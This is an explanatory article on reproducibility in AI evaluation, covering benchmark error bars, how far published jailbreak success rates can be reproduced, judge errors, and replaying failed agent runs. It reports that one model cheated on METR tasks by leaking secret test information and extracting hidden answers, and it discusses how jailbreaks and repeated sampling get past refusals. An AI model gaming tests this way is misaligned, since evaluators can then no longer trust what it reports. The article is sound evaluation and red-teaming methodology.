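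Repeated attempts are also much less useful without a reliable checker. Lean can pick out the one valid proof among 40 attempts, but a customer who gets 40 business plans has no similarly reliable way to tell which one is good.

The formula applies to a single problem. Using it with a benchmark's average score can give a badly wrong answer, because the problems differ in difficulty. OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in a single attempt. If every task had a 55.9% chance of success, Sol would solve about 96% of them within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, because it could do many of the tasks almost every time and many others almost never.

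Astra's results on the Erdős problems are even more lopsided. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the five problems above and in none of 172 attempts at 56 others, each of which it tried two to five times. But two to five failures are weak evidence about any single problem. If Astra could solve a problem half the time, it would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The success rates for the solved problems are uncertain too. One success in three attempts is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 91%, at 95% confidence.

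By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately and doesn't count them towards any model's score. They still affect later repeats of the evaluation, because the answers may be in a future model's training data. Epoch AI can compare models on the problems that were still open when the training data ended, but there will be fewer of them.

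### Error bars

A benchmark score is an estimate, and the standard error is the usual measure of its precision. For *n* independent questions, each either right or wrong, and a score of *p*, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Astra's 2 out of 68 is a score of 2.9%, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The error bars on Epoch AI's chart extend one standard error in each direction, which usually covers the true value about two-thirds of the time. A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors, but here that would give a range from −1% to 7%, which includes impossible negative scores because the approximation works badly with so few successes. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 10%.

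That range is consistent with the prediction that a second run would score 3% again, because the standard error describes how Astra might do on another 68 problems of the same kind, not on the same 68. Even for that purpose, it is probably a little too small, because Bloom chose the problems by hand and seven of them concern Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A single insight could in principle solve all seven, although Adamczewski and Bloom would find that very surprising.

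Comparing two models on the same questions requires a different calculation. Suppose model A gets 160 of 200 questions right and model B gets 150, so A leads by 5 percentage points. If the two had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.2 percentage points, and A's lead could easily be luck.

But they answered the same questions, so the evaluator can ignore the ones on which they agree. Say both models get 146 right and 36 wrong, A alone gets 14 right, and B alone gets 4 right. The standard error of the difference is then

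√((14 + 4) / 200² − 0.05² / 200) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 points. The same 5-point lead is now more than twice its standard error. Two equally good models would produce a 14–4 split or a more uneven one only about 3% of the time. The evaluator gains this precision without running anything again, but she needs both models' answers to each question, not just their totals.

In the official Erdős run, Astra's results differ from those of each of the other four models on only two problems, both of which Astra solved. When two equally good models differ on two problems, one of them would solve both half the time. The extra attempts are much better evidence, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than the official budget, while each of the other four models failed at both.

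Noise also makes the highest of several scores misleading. OpenAI's table reports each model's highest score at any effort level. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort. The extra effort probably didn't make it worse at the games, so the 99.9% probably includes some luck, and a repeat at high effort would more likely score slightly lower than higher. The difference is trivial here, but reporting the highest score can change the order of two nearly tied models.

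### When the rules of scoring decide the result

An error bar doesn't account for how results would change if the same runs were scored differently. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June 2026. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time.

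Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on the same harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and the estimate depended heavily on the decision:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, METR's standard method, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours
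- about 71 hours if METR discards the attempts with cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success

All three estimates come from the same runs of the same model, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest and far outside the lowest estimate's confidence interval.

Counting cheating as failure measures what Sol achieved by permitted means, but it may underestimate Sol's abilities, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as success measures how often Sol got an answer accepted by any means. That could interest someone worried about models getting past checks by cheating, but it is weak evidence of whether Sol can do the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been among the most informative.

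For comparisons with earlier models, 11.3 hours is the natural choice, because METR scored those models by the same rule. But METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that this didn't change its conclusions.)

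Agreeing on a scoring rule would not make the measurement fully repeatable either. METR believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator who forbids exploits more explicitly might therefore get a different time horizon from the same model, even if she counts every cheat as a failure.

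## Repeating published jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Evaluators use them in red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or model judge counts as successful.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked whether published success rates could be reproduced when someone else builds the attack. They used AI agents to turn the descriptions of 30 attacks into working code. One agent wrote a plan based on the attack's paper, a second wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line. The agents could also read the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight. Rebuilding an attack took 28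 minutes on average.

Fang and colleagues then ran each attack under one of the settings reported in its paper, with the same target model and source of harmful requests and, where feasible, the same judge. For three results that had originally relied on human judges, they replaced the judges with GPT-4o.

On average, the reproduced rates were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. But this is mostly because the gaps in the two directions cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the average gap was just under 6 points. It was 5 points or less for 18 of the attacks and more than 10 points for these six:

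| Attack | Published rate | Reproduced rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Many of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. A success rate of 80% measured on 50 requests, a common number in jailbreak studies, has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points.

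A one-sided rule also raised the average. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, a more capable agent looked for the fault and tried to repair it. The agent did not check attacks that did much better than published. It worked on six attacks and improved five. Without these repairs, the average reproduced rate would have been between 1 and 2 points below the published one.

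Some of the large gaps have known causes. The rebuilt SATA-MLM retried more persistently when a generation failed, so at least part of its 20-point gain comes from a stronger attack rather than a more faithful copy. The rebuilt ISA fell short even though its core logic matched the original's. Fang and colleagues think the shortfall came from details such as message formatting and the default limit on answer length.

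Access to the original code raised success rates when Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both with and without it. The average was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The difference was about 5 percentage points for a simple template-based attack and 49 for GTA, which involves a long exchange with the target. They chose some of the five attacks for their unusually high reproduced rates, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. In the full set, the 22 attacks with code averaged 2 points above their published rates, and the eight without it averaged 4.5 points below.

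Two attacks can also have the same success rate but work differently, so Fang and colleagues compared four of the rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand. They found only minor discrepancies. They also ran the original and rebuilt versions of another attack on three requests, and both succeeded on the same two and failed on the third.

### When two success rates are comparable

Suppose one attack succeeds on 65% of requests and another on 40%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when such a difference shows that one attack is better, or that one model is safer. They start from the premise that such a conclusion extends beyond the requests tested. Calling an attack better means it would also do better on other requests of the same kind, so each measured rate is an estimate of an underlying probability.

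The next premise is that the two underlying probabilities are comparable. In medicine, it would be misleading to compare the two-year survival rate under one treatment with the three-year survival rate under another. For a jailbreak, the probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, the attacker's resources and access, and how the evaluator combines several attempts at one request. The last premise is that each measured rate is a valid estimate of its probability. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

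Chouldechova and colleagues find that published comparisons often fail on one of these two points. In one comparison, a new attack had a success rate of 89% against a Llama 2 model, and an older attack called GCG had 31% against the same model. But the new attack generated 392 responses to each request under various sampling settings, and the request counted as a success if the most promising response passed. GCG got one final response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, by the formula for repeated attempts used above for the Erdős problems.

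The researchers behind the new attack had concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under almost all settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. If one request in five always succeeds and the others never do, the success rate is 20% whether each request gets one response or 49. If every response to every request has a 20% chance of success, the rate for a single response is still 20%, but at least one of 49 responses will almost always succeed.

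Repeating a plain request can therefore work almost as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best scored 88% and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that anyone who reports a jailbreak's best result from 50 attempts should also report the success rate from repeating the plain request 50 times.

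The results also depend on which requests are used. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests in that comparison are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A model that answers requests like these isn't necessarily unsafe. Comparing categories is also a problem, because nobody has checked whether requests about fraud, for example, are as hard to get answered as requests about weapons.

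### Judges that make mistakes

If *p* is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successful.

Suppose an attack really succeeds against each of two models 10% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes. It wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe responses and 12% of the second's, perhaps because the second model discusses a request at length before declining it. The observed rates are

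- 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8% for the first model
- 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.90 = 19.8% for the second

The second model looks almost twice as vulnerable, although the two are equally safe. This error can happen even when the same judge scores both models with the same overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% when both true rates are 50%.

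They also point to signs of this problem in published results. One research team noticed that its judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In the same team's tests, the attack's success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reverses which model appears more vulnerable.

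An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for *p*:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second model above, this gives (0.198 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12), or 10%, the true rate. But she needs the error rates for that particular model and attack. If she uses the first model's false-positive rate of 2% instead, she gets 20.2%, which is no better than the uncorrected 19.8%. So people have to label a sample of responses for every combination of model and attack she wants to compare.

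Estimates of how often judges are wrong vary a lot. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six widely used judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, 730 in all. The best, called JADES, had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, which sounds respectable, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. (The first set comes from the developers of JADES, which might have favoured it, but JADES also did best on the second.)

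*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on about 6,600 responses and finds that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average, a much worse result than Mu's. But people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample contains few of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The HarmBench judge appears in both, and it agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of Mu's first set, which includes refusals.

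When successes are rare, the choice of judge can change the measured success rate by an order of magnitude. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports scoring the same 12 million responses from a small Qwen model with two judges. The success rate was 4.4% with one judge and 0.3% with the other.

### One benchmark, three ways to score it

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues looked at how such choices affect a whole benchmark. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the results in three ways: keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success; a classifier trained on human preferences; and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which rates whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

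Averaged over all attacks and models, the success rate was 68.3% with keyword matching, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with Qwen3-30B. The differences were much bigger for individual attacks:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

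Attacks in languages with little training data ranked first out of eight under two of the procedures and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step picked for this attack, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The DeepInception results show that the classifier isn't simply a stricter judge than Qwen3-30B, since it found no successes where Qwen3-30B found 56 out of 150.

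The number of attempts also changed the ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% when it could generate up to 25 responses, and DeepInception scored 32% with one response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks up to five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

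They then sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each, at the default temperature of the software they used. With a single response per request, all three procedures had reported a success rate of 0%. With 100, keyword matching reported 100%, the classifier 80% and Qwen3-30B 50%. A rough manual check by one of the researchers found a real success for about 42% of the requests. So a model that refuses once may still comply later, and an evaluator who tests each request once would miss it. (A later case deals with forecasting such failures when every attempt so far has failed.)

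Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, it will report a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if the model never complies.

The problem can be worse when a judge also guides the attack. An attack that keeps responses the judge rates highly will collect harmful ones, but also safe ones that the judge mistakes for harmful. If the same judge does the final scoring, it will tend to repeat these mistakes and count the safe responses as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that many attacks inflate their success rates through judge errors, and singles out a method that may sample up to 10,000 responses per request.

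In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B helped to write the prompts for PAP, judged the intermediate results in PAIR, and scored both attacks at the end. They disclose this overlap as a limitation but didn't measure its effect, and their results don't show whether it biased the scores. PAP scored far higher when judged by Qwen3-30B than by the classifier, as one would expect if the overlap inflated its score. But PAIR scored lower with Qwen3-30B, even though that model had directly guided its search. Finding out would require scoring the same saved responses with an independent judge and comparing both sets of scores with human labels.

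*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes a safer arrangement. A fast scorer steers the attack, and a panel of five models from five developers decides afterwards whether it succeeded, with at least four having to agree. By the formula above, the panel's errors can still distort the differences between models, because it can make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's. The study argues that they don't, because the panel is the same for every target. It also checks whether the models' ranking holds when the number of judges who must agree varies from one to five. This helps, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that all five judges share.

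### The old model and the patched one

Someone who repeats a published jailbreak may want to know whether the original result was right, or whether a current model is safe from the attack. Checking the original result requires the original model. Nine of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* targeted GPT-4, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in 2026. Software security has a similar problem. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), researchers failed to reproduce 32 of 150 known vulnerabilities, in 22 cases because they couldn't set up the software environment the attack needed.

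To see how the attacks work on other models, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 on ten models with one judge and one source of requests. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, the average success rate was 29.5%. The TAP attack, which had succeeded on 86% of requests in the reproduction with GPT-4o, never succeeded on GPT-5.1, but JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded on 91% of requests with GPT-4o and 94% with GPT-5.1. The openly released gpt-oss-120b was the most robust model, with an average success rate of 9%. Half of the attacks never succeeded on it, but one worked 82% of the time, and a developer who had tested only a few attacks could easily have missed that one.

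A 0% success rate shows only that a particular version of an attack no longer works on the tested requests. The underlying weakness may remain if the model has just learned to recognise the wording of the published prompts. Suppose a developer trains a model on examples of a jailbreak, and the jailbreak's success rate falls from 90% to zero. If variants written after the patch succeed 40% of the time, the fix is partial, and repeating the original prompts won't reveal this.

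### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Fang and colleagues want to keep a shared, growing collection of attacks that anyone can run in the same way. The main objection is that real attackers don't stick to a published list. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that none of 12 published defences withstood strong attacks adapted to them. They also report that human red-teamers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none.

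This is a strong reason not to treat a good score on a fixed test as evidence of safety against a determined attacker, but fixed tests are still useful. If an old attack works on a new model, the weakness is real. Fixed tests are also easy enough to run after every update, so they can catch a change that reintroduces an old weakness. An adaptive test takes more effort, and its result depends on the skill of the people or programs attacking the model, which is hard to reproduce.

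Evaluators can make adaptive tests more comparable by fixing the attackers' resources instead of their prompts. They could give each team the same number of hours and queries and the same information about the defences, and use an independent judge whose error rates they have checked for each model. The prompts would then differ between models, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that procedures can differ in a valid comparison as long as they measure the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, since an attack that is less successful than another with five attempts may be more successful with 25.

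Two teams with equal budgets can still differ in skill, and a team that has just broken one model will start on the next with more experience. Adaptive tests are therefore better at finding weaknesses than at ranking similarly robust models. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, finding a serious weakness usually matters more than the ranking, and a single verified jailbreak is enough to show that such a weakness exists.

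## Replaying failed agent runs from their logs

To repeat a jailbreak, an evaluator usually needs only the prompts and the model. But an agent that fails at step 40 has already read pages, changed files and collected the results of 39 steps. The evaluator can either rerun the task and hope the agent runs into the same problem, or replay the run from step 40.

*Repair or Resample?*, published in August 2026, compares these two approaches. The researchers gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), in which several language-model agents work together by exchanging messages. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times with a full rerun and three times with SymTrace, a replay tool they had built.

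| | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reproduced the failure | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Failures reproduced in all three attempts | 41.4% | 52.4% |

If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring in a rerun, only 31% would have recurred in all three reruns. The actual figure was 41%, so some failures recur almost every time and others much less often. All the agents ran on the same hosted DeepSeek model at temperature zero, so outcomes varied a lot even at that setting.

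### What counted as the same failure

A new run counted as a reproduction only if its log contained evidence of an error with the same category and mechanism, at a corresponding point in the task. Failing the task again for another reason didn't count. In the researchers' example of a changed failure, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because the server had received too many requests.

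A language model made these judgements. A second check of 72 of them confirmed five mistakes. In all five, the model had missed a real reproduction, so the true rates are probably slightly higher than those in the table.

To choose where each replay should start, three annotators independently marked the earliest step with a correctable error that led to the failure, and a fourth made the final decision. The first three all chose the same step in 74% of cases. SymTrace restores everything before that step but lets the agent generate the step again, which gives it a chance to avoid the mistake. In one case, AG2 received the same prefix three times and gave three different unsupported answers.

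Most prefixes were also very short, and in 71% of cases SymTrace restored only two or three recorded events. In those cases, its reproduction rate was about 10 percentage points higher than a full rerun's. The advantage grew to 18 points with four to eight events and 26 points with nine or more. Replay is therefore most useful for long runs that go wrong late.

### How to build a replay

The log contains what the agent read and wrote, but the agent's next step may also depend on files, databases, the clock and random numbers. To replay a run from a chosen step, the evaluator has to restore all of these to their state just before that step. If she saved a snapshot at that point, she can load it. Otherwise, she has to start from the initial state and repeat the logged actions up to that step.

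Someone stepping forward through a failed run can feed the recorded tool results back to the agent. SymTrace does this by restarting the system with the original task and settings and intercepting every call to a model or tool. If a call matches the log in position and content, SymTrace returns the recorded result without contacting the model or tool. Otherwise, it stops the replay. Once the replay reaches a chosen step, SymTrace lets calls go through to the models and tools again.

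Replaying an agent's recorded results doesn't redo the changes it made to outside systems such as databases. Suppose an agent created a customer account at step 10, and the replay starts at step 20. The agent has read that the account exists, but the database doesn't contain it, so the next attempt to use the account fails for a new reason. SymTrace guarantees a faithful replay only if someone resets or restores any outside state that the agent still needs. The researchers included all 536 failures whether or not this condition held, and 70 of the 200 tasks required the agent to change data. Some failures may therefore not have recurred in replay because those changes were missing.

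The evaluator can also execute the tool calls again, which would recreate the account. But it could also send a customer a second email or charge her card twice, so this is safe only in an isolated copy of the environment. The results may also differ from those in the log. (A later case uses a model to simulate the tools instead.)

The clock matters because, for example, a login that was valid during the original run may have expired before the replay. To reproduce the random numbers, the evaluator needs both the seed and the position the program had reached in the sequence that the seed determines, because the program has already used part of that sequence.

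### Where replays go wrong

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how faithfully recorded runs can be repeated in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Venmo. Liu and Lu took all 71 failures from an old set of runs by a GPT-4o agent and reran the agent's recorded code without a model. They compared the printed output, the database changes and the grader's verdict with the originals.

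With the original seed and other declared settings, 42 of the 71 replays matched on all three checks. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. But much of this gap came from differences in printed text:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
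| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

(The remaining run was too slow to finish in the time allowed.)

Most of the differences in printed text came from login tokens, the codes that prove a user has logged in. Each token contains an expiry time that AppWorld sets partly at random. All 41 runs with at most one login matched on all three checks under both methods. Of the 30 runs with more than one login, one matched with the declared settings and 27 matched with the resets.

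Such differences in the printed text rarely affected the final database. But Liu and Lu point out that a live agent reads this text and could react to it, so an evaluator can safely ignore the differences only when the code is fixed in advance.

Two replays can match on all three checks and still continue differently, because the checks don't compare hidden state that affects what happens next. In one run with 20 logins, both methods passed every check, but the logins produced 20 different tokens with the declared settings and the same token every time with the resets.

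Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and made a request with the first one. When the tokens differed, the app accepted the request and added a row to its playlist data. When they were identical, logging out had cancelled both, so the app rejected the request. The database changes that Liu and Lu had compared didn't include the list of cancelled tokens. Resetting the generator before every step makes more replays match, but it can also change how the apps behave afterwards.

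In this version of AppWorld, running the test oracle (the program that grades the final state) changed which databases the export function read from. If Liu and Lu had exported the database changes after grading instead of before, ten good replays would have looked faulty, and the number of matches with the resets would have fallen from 68 to 58. Keeping references to the original databases before grading fixed all ten. They found no evidence that the grades were wrong.

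These rates come from one agent on one old version of AppWorld, and 12 cases from another benchmark showed no discrepancies. The rates are good evidence of what an evaluator should check, but not of how often she will find a problem.

### The argument for executed counterfactuals

Evaluators usually explain an agent's failure by reading the transcript, or having a model read it, and naming the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this method can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened before it. *MASIF*, the study of cooperating agents that used no-op replays, found local errors in 75% of failed runs but also in 54% of successful ones.

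Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from their own analysis of a safety benchmark that hides malicious content in material the agent reads. Responses from online services carried the content behind 84.9% of the unsafe actions, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the benchmark's tasks, so the first figure does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is not clear evidence that the way the content arrived made a difference.

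They propose that anyone who says an agent failed because of something in its history should test the claim by changing that part of the history. She restores the state at a chosen point, changes only what the agent reads about its past, and lets the same agent continue. She then compares the result with a continuation from the unchanged history. They describe four kinds of change:

- correcting errors in the history
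- attributing the same text to a different source, such as the user instead of the agent itself
- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error that didn't occur

Running the agent with a long, harmless history helps to separate the effect of an error from the effect of the history's length. If the agent does as badly as it did with the error in its history, the length may be the problem.

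This method measures only the effect of what the agent reads. If the agent deleted a file and the evaluator removes the deletion from its history, the file is still missing, so the agent's history no longer matches the disk. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the evaluator has to start the replay from a point before the deletion.

The comparison also depends on how accurately the state was restored, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp want evaluators to publish a replay certificate, which measures how often restored runs agree with a reference run when a fixed procedure chooses the actions. The reference can be either the original run, continued without interruption, or a run rebuilt by repeating the logged steps. Evaluators decide in advance how much agreement their claims need.

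Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrate the need for a certificate with 24 states in a test environment called AgentCE-Bench. A fixed script replaced the model, and the tools failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. They saved a snapshot of each state, restored it in a new process with the same seed, and compared the continuation with the original run. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 differed from the original at the 5% failure rate and 20 differed at the 20% rate.

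However, five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, because they all made the same error. The snapshot didn't include the position in the random number sequence, so every copy started from the beginning, even though the original run had already used some of the numbers. An evaluator who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was exact. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates.

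By this standard, the checks in *Repair or Resample?* are incomplete. All 6,159 events that SymTrace restored matched the log, which shows that the agents received the same information as before, but not that the websites and databases were in the same state.

It is less clear how much the missing random state would matter in practice. The script in the AgentCE-Bench experiment retried failed calls, and its final grade was the same in every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether a model would have behaved differently, and neither of their examples follows the full procedure they recommend. Their results justify checking restored states but don't show that unchecked states have led other researchers to wrong conclusions.

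Restored runs don't always have to match the originals exactly. If the claim is about a failure rate, it is enough to show that restored and original runs fail at the same rate, within a margin set in advance. With hosted models, comparing rates may be the only option. In a small test of one hosted model with a fixed seed, none of four repeated requests gave the same answer, while all 34 repeated requests did on a server that Pakhomov and Nijkamp controlled.

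### Why a changed replay needs an unchanged one

Suppose an engineer restores a failed run, corrects one step and replays it many times. If 20% of these replays fail, compared with 60% of replays without the correction (no-op replays), the correction reduced the failure rate by 40 percentage points. Comparing the corrected replays with only the original failed run would put the reduction at 80 points, because it would also count the 40 points that came from giving the agent another try.

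She needs enough replays of both kinds to measure the difference. With ten each, the difference has a standard error of 20 points, so even a 40-point improvement could plausibly be luck. With 50 each, the standard error is about 9 points.

In the reproduction test, 19% of SymTrace's no-op replays and 32% of the full reruns didn't reproduce the original failure. An engineer who assumes a change worked because the original failure didn't recur would therefore often credit a change that does nothing. Successful runs can also fail when repeated. The researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

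*MASIF* shows how misleading the success rate after a repair can be without a control:

| System and benchmark | Failed runs that succeeded on a no-op replay | After a repair | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 |
| AG2, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 |
| AG2, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 |
| AG2, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 |
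| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

Judged only by the success rate after a repair, the repairs on GSMPlus, a set of maths problems, look slightly better than those on MetaGPT, although they added far less. (The last three differences could be due to chance.)

A no-op replay, which serves as the control, can either keep the original action at the chosen step or have the agent generate that step again. *MASIF* keeps the action, and SymTrace's reproduction test regenerates it. To test whether a particular action caused the failure, an engineer should keep that action in the control. To test a new system prompt, she should have the control regenerate the step, because the agent also regenerates it under the new prompt.

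*Repair or Resample?* also tests a repair method that looks for suspicious steps, restores the run to just before one and tells the agent what seems to be wrong. With one attempt per failure, this method repaired 20.1% of the failures. Rerunning the task from the start up to three times repaired 6.9%, and replaying from a random step with a general instruction to check for mistakes repaired 3.7%, so replaying alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the method differs from the random-step replays in both starting step and instruction, and the paper doesn't test these differences separately or include a no-op replay from the suspicious step.

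The comparison with full reruns is also doubtful. The logs record 1,021 model calls for at least 1,534 reruns, or fewer than one per rerun. Many reruns may have stopped almost immediately, or the logs may be incomplete. The instructions for the reruns also called for only a final answer and a note about what evidence would be needed, which may have encouraged guessing. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. A rerun passed with the accepted answer of 30%, but it hadn't fixed the original problem, since its output attributed the answer to general historical patterns instead of the required data.

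### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use replays with a control to test how well models diagnose other agents' failures. The failures come from small models doing simulated office work for an online retailer, such as issuing refunds and handling product recalls. A program checks whether the final state is right, so no judge is needed.

The model being tested reads the full transcript of a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a single replacement action. The benchmark repeats the recorded actions up to that step, checking that every tool result is identical. It then executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. For the control, it does the same with the agent's original action at the same step. The score for the diagnosis is

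score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Canale and Soulis used 62 failures that were unlikely to disappear by chance. In each, the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts and had recovered in at most one of five no-op replays from just before its first irreversible action.

Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models tested. Its replacements led to success in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 points more than the control. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3. But none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and Haiku's score rose to 47.4 in a separate test at maximum effort. The results are therefore weak evidence of which model is best, but they show that the leading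 models can repair about half of these failures with one action.

The control's success rate depended heavily on the starting step. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own actions, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. At the steps the models chose, subtracting the control's success rate lowered their scores by only about 2 to 12 points, because the agent rarely recovered from those steps on its own. Grok's improvement would have looked like 28 points instead of 51 if it had been measured against the random steps.

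A plausible correction can also lower the success rate. In one 44-step run, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and all five continuations of each replacement succeeded, compared with one of five in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund amount at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so it scored −60.

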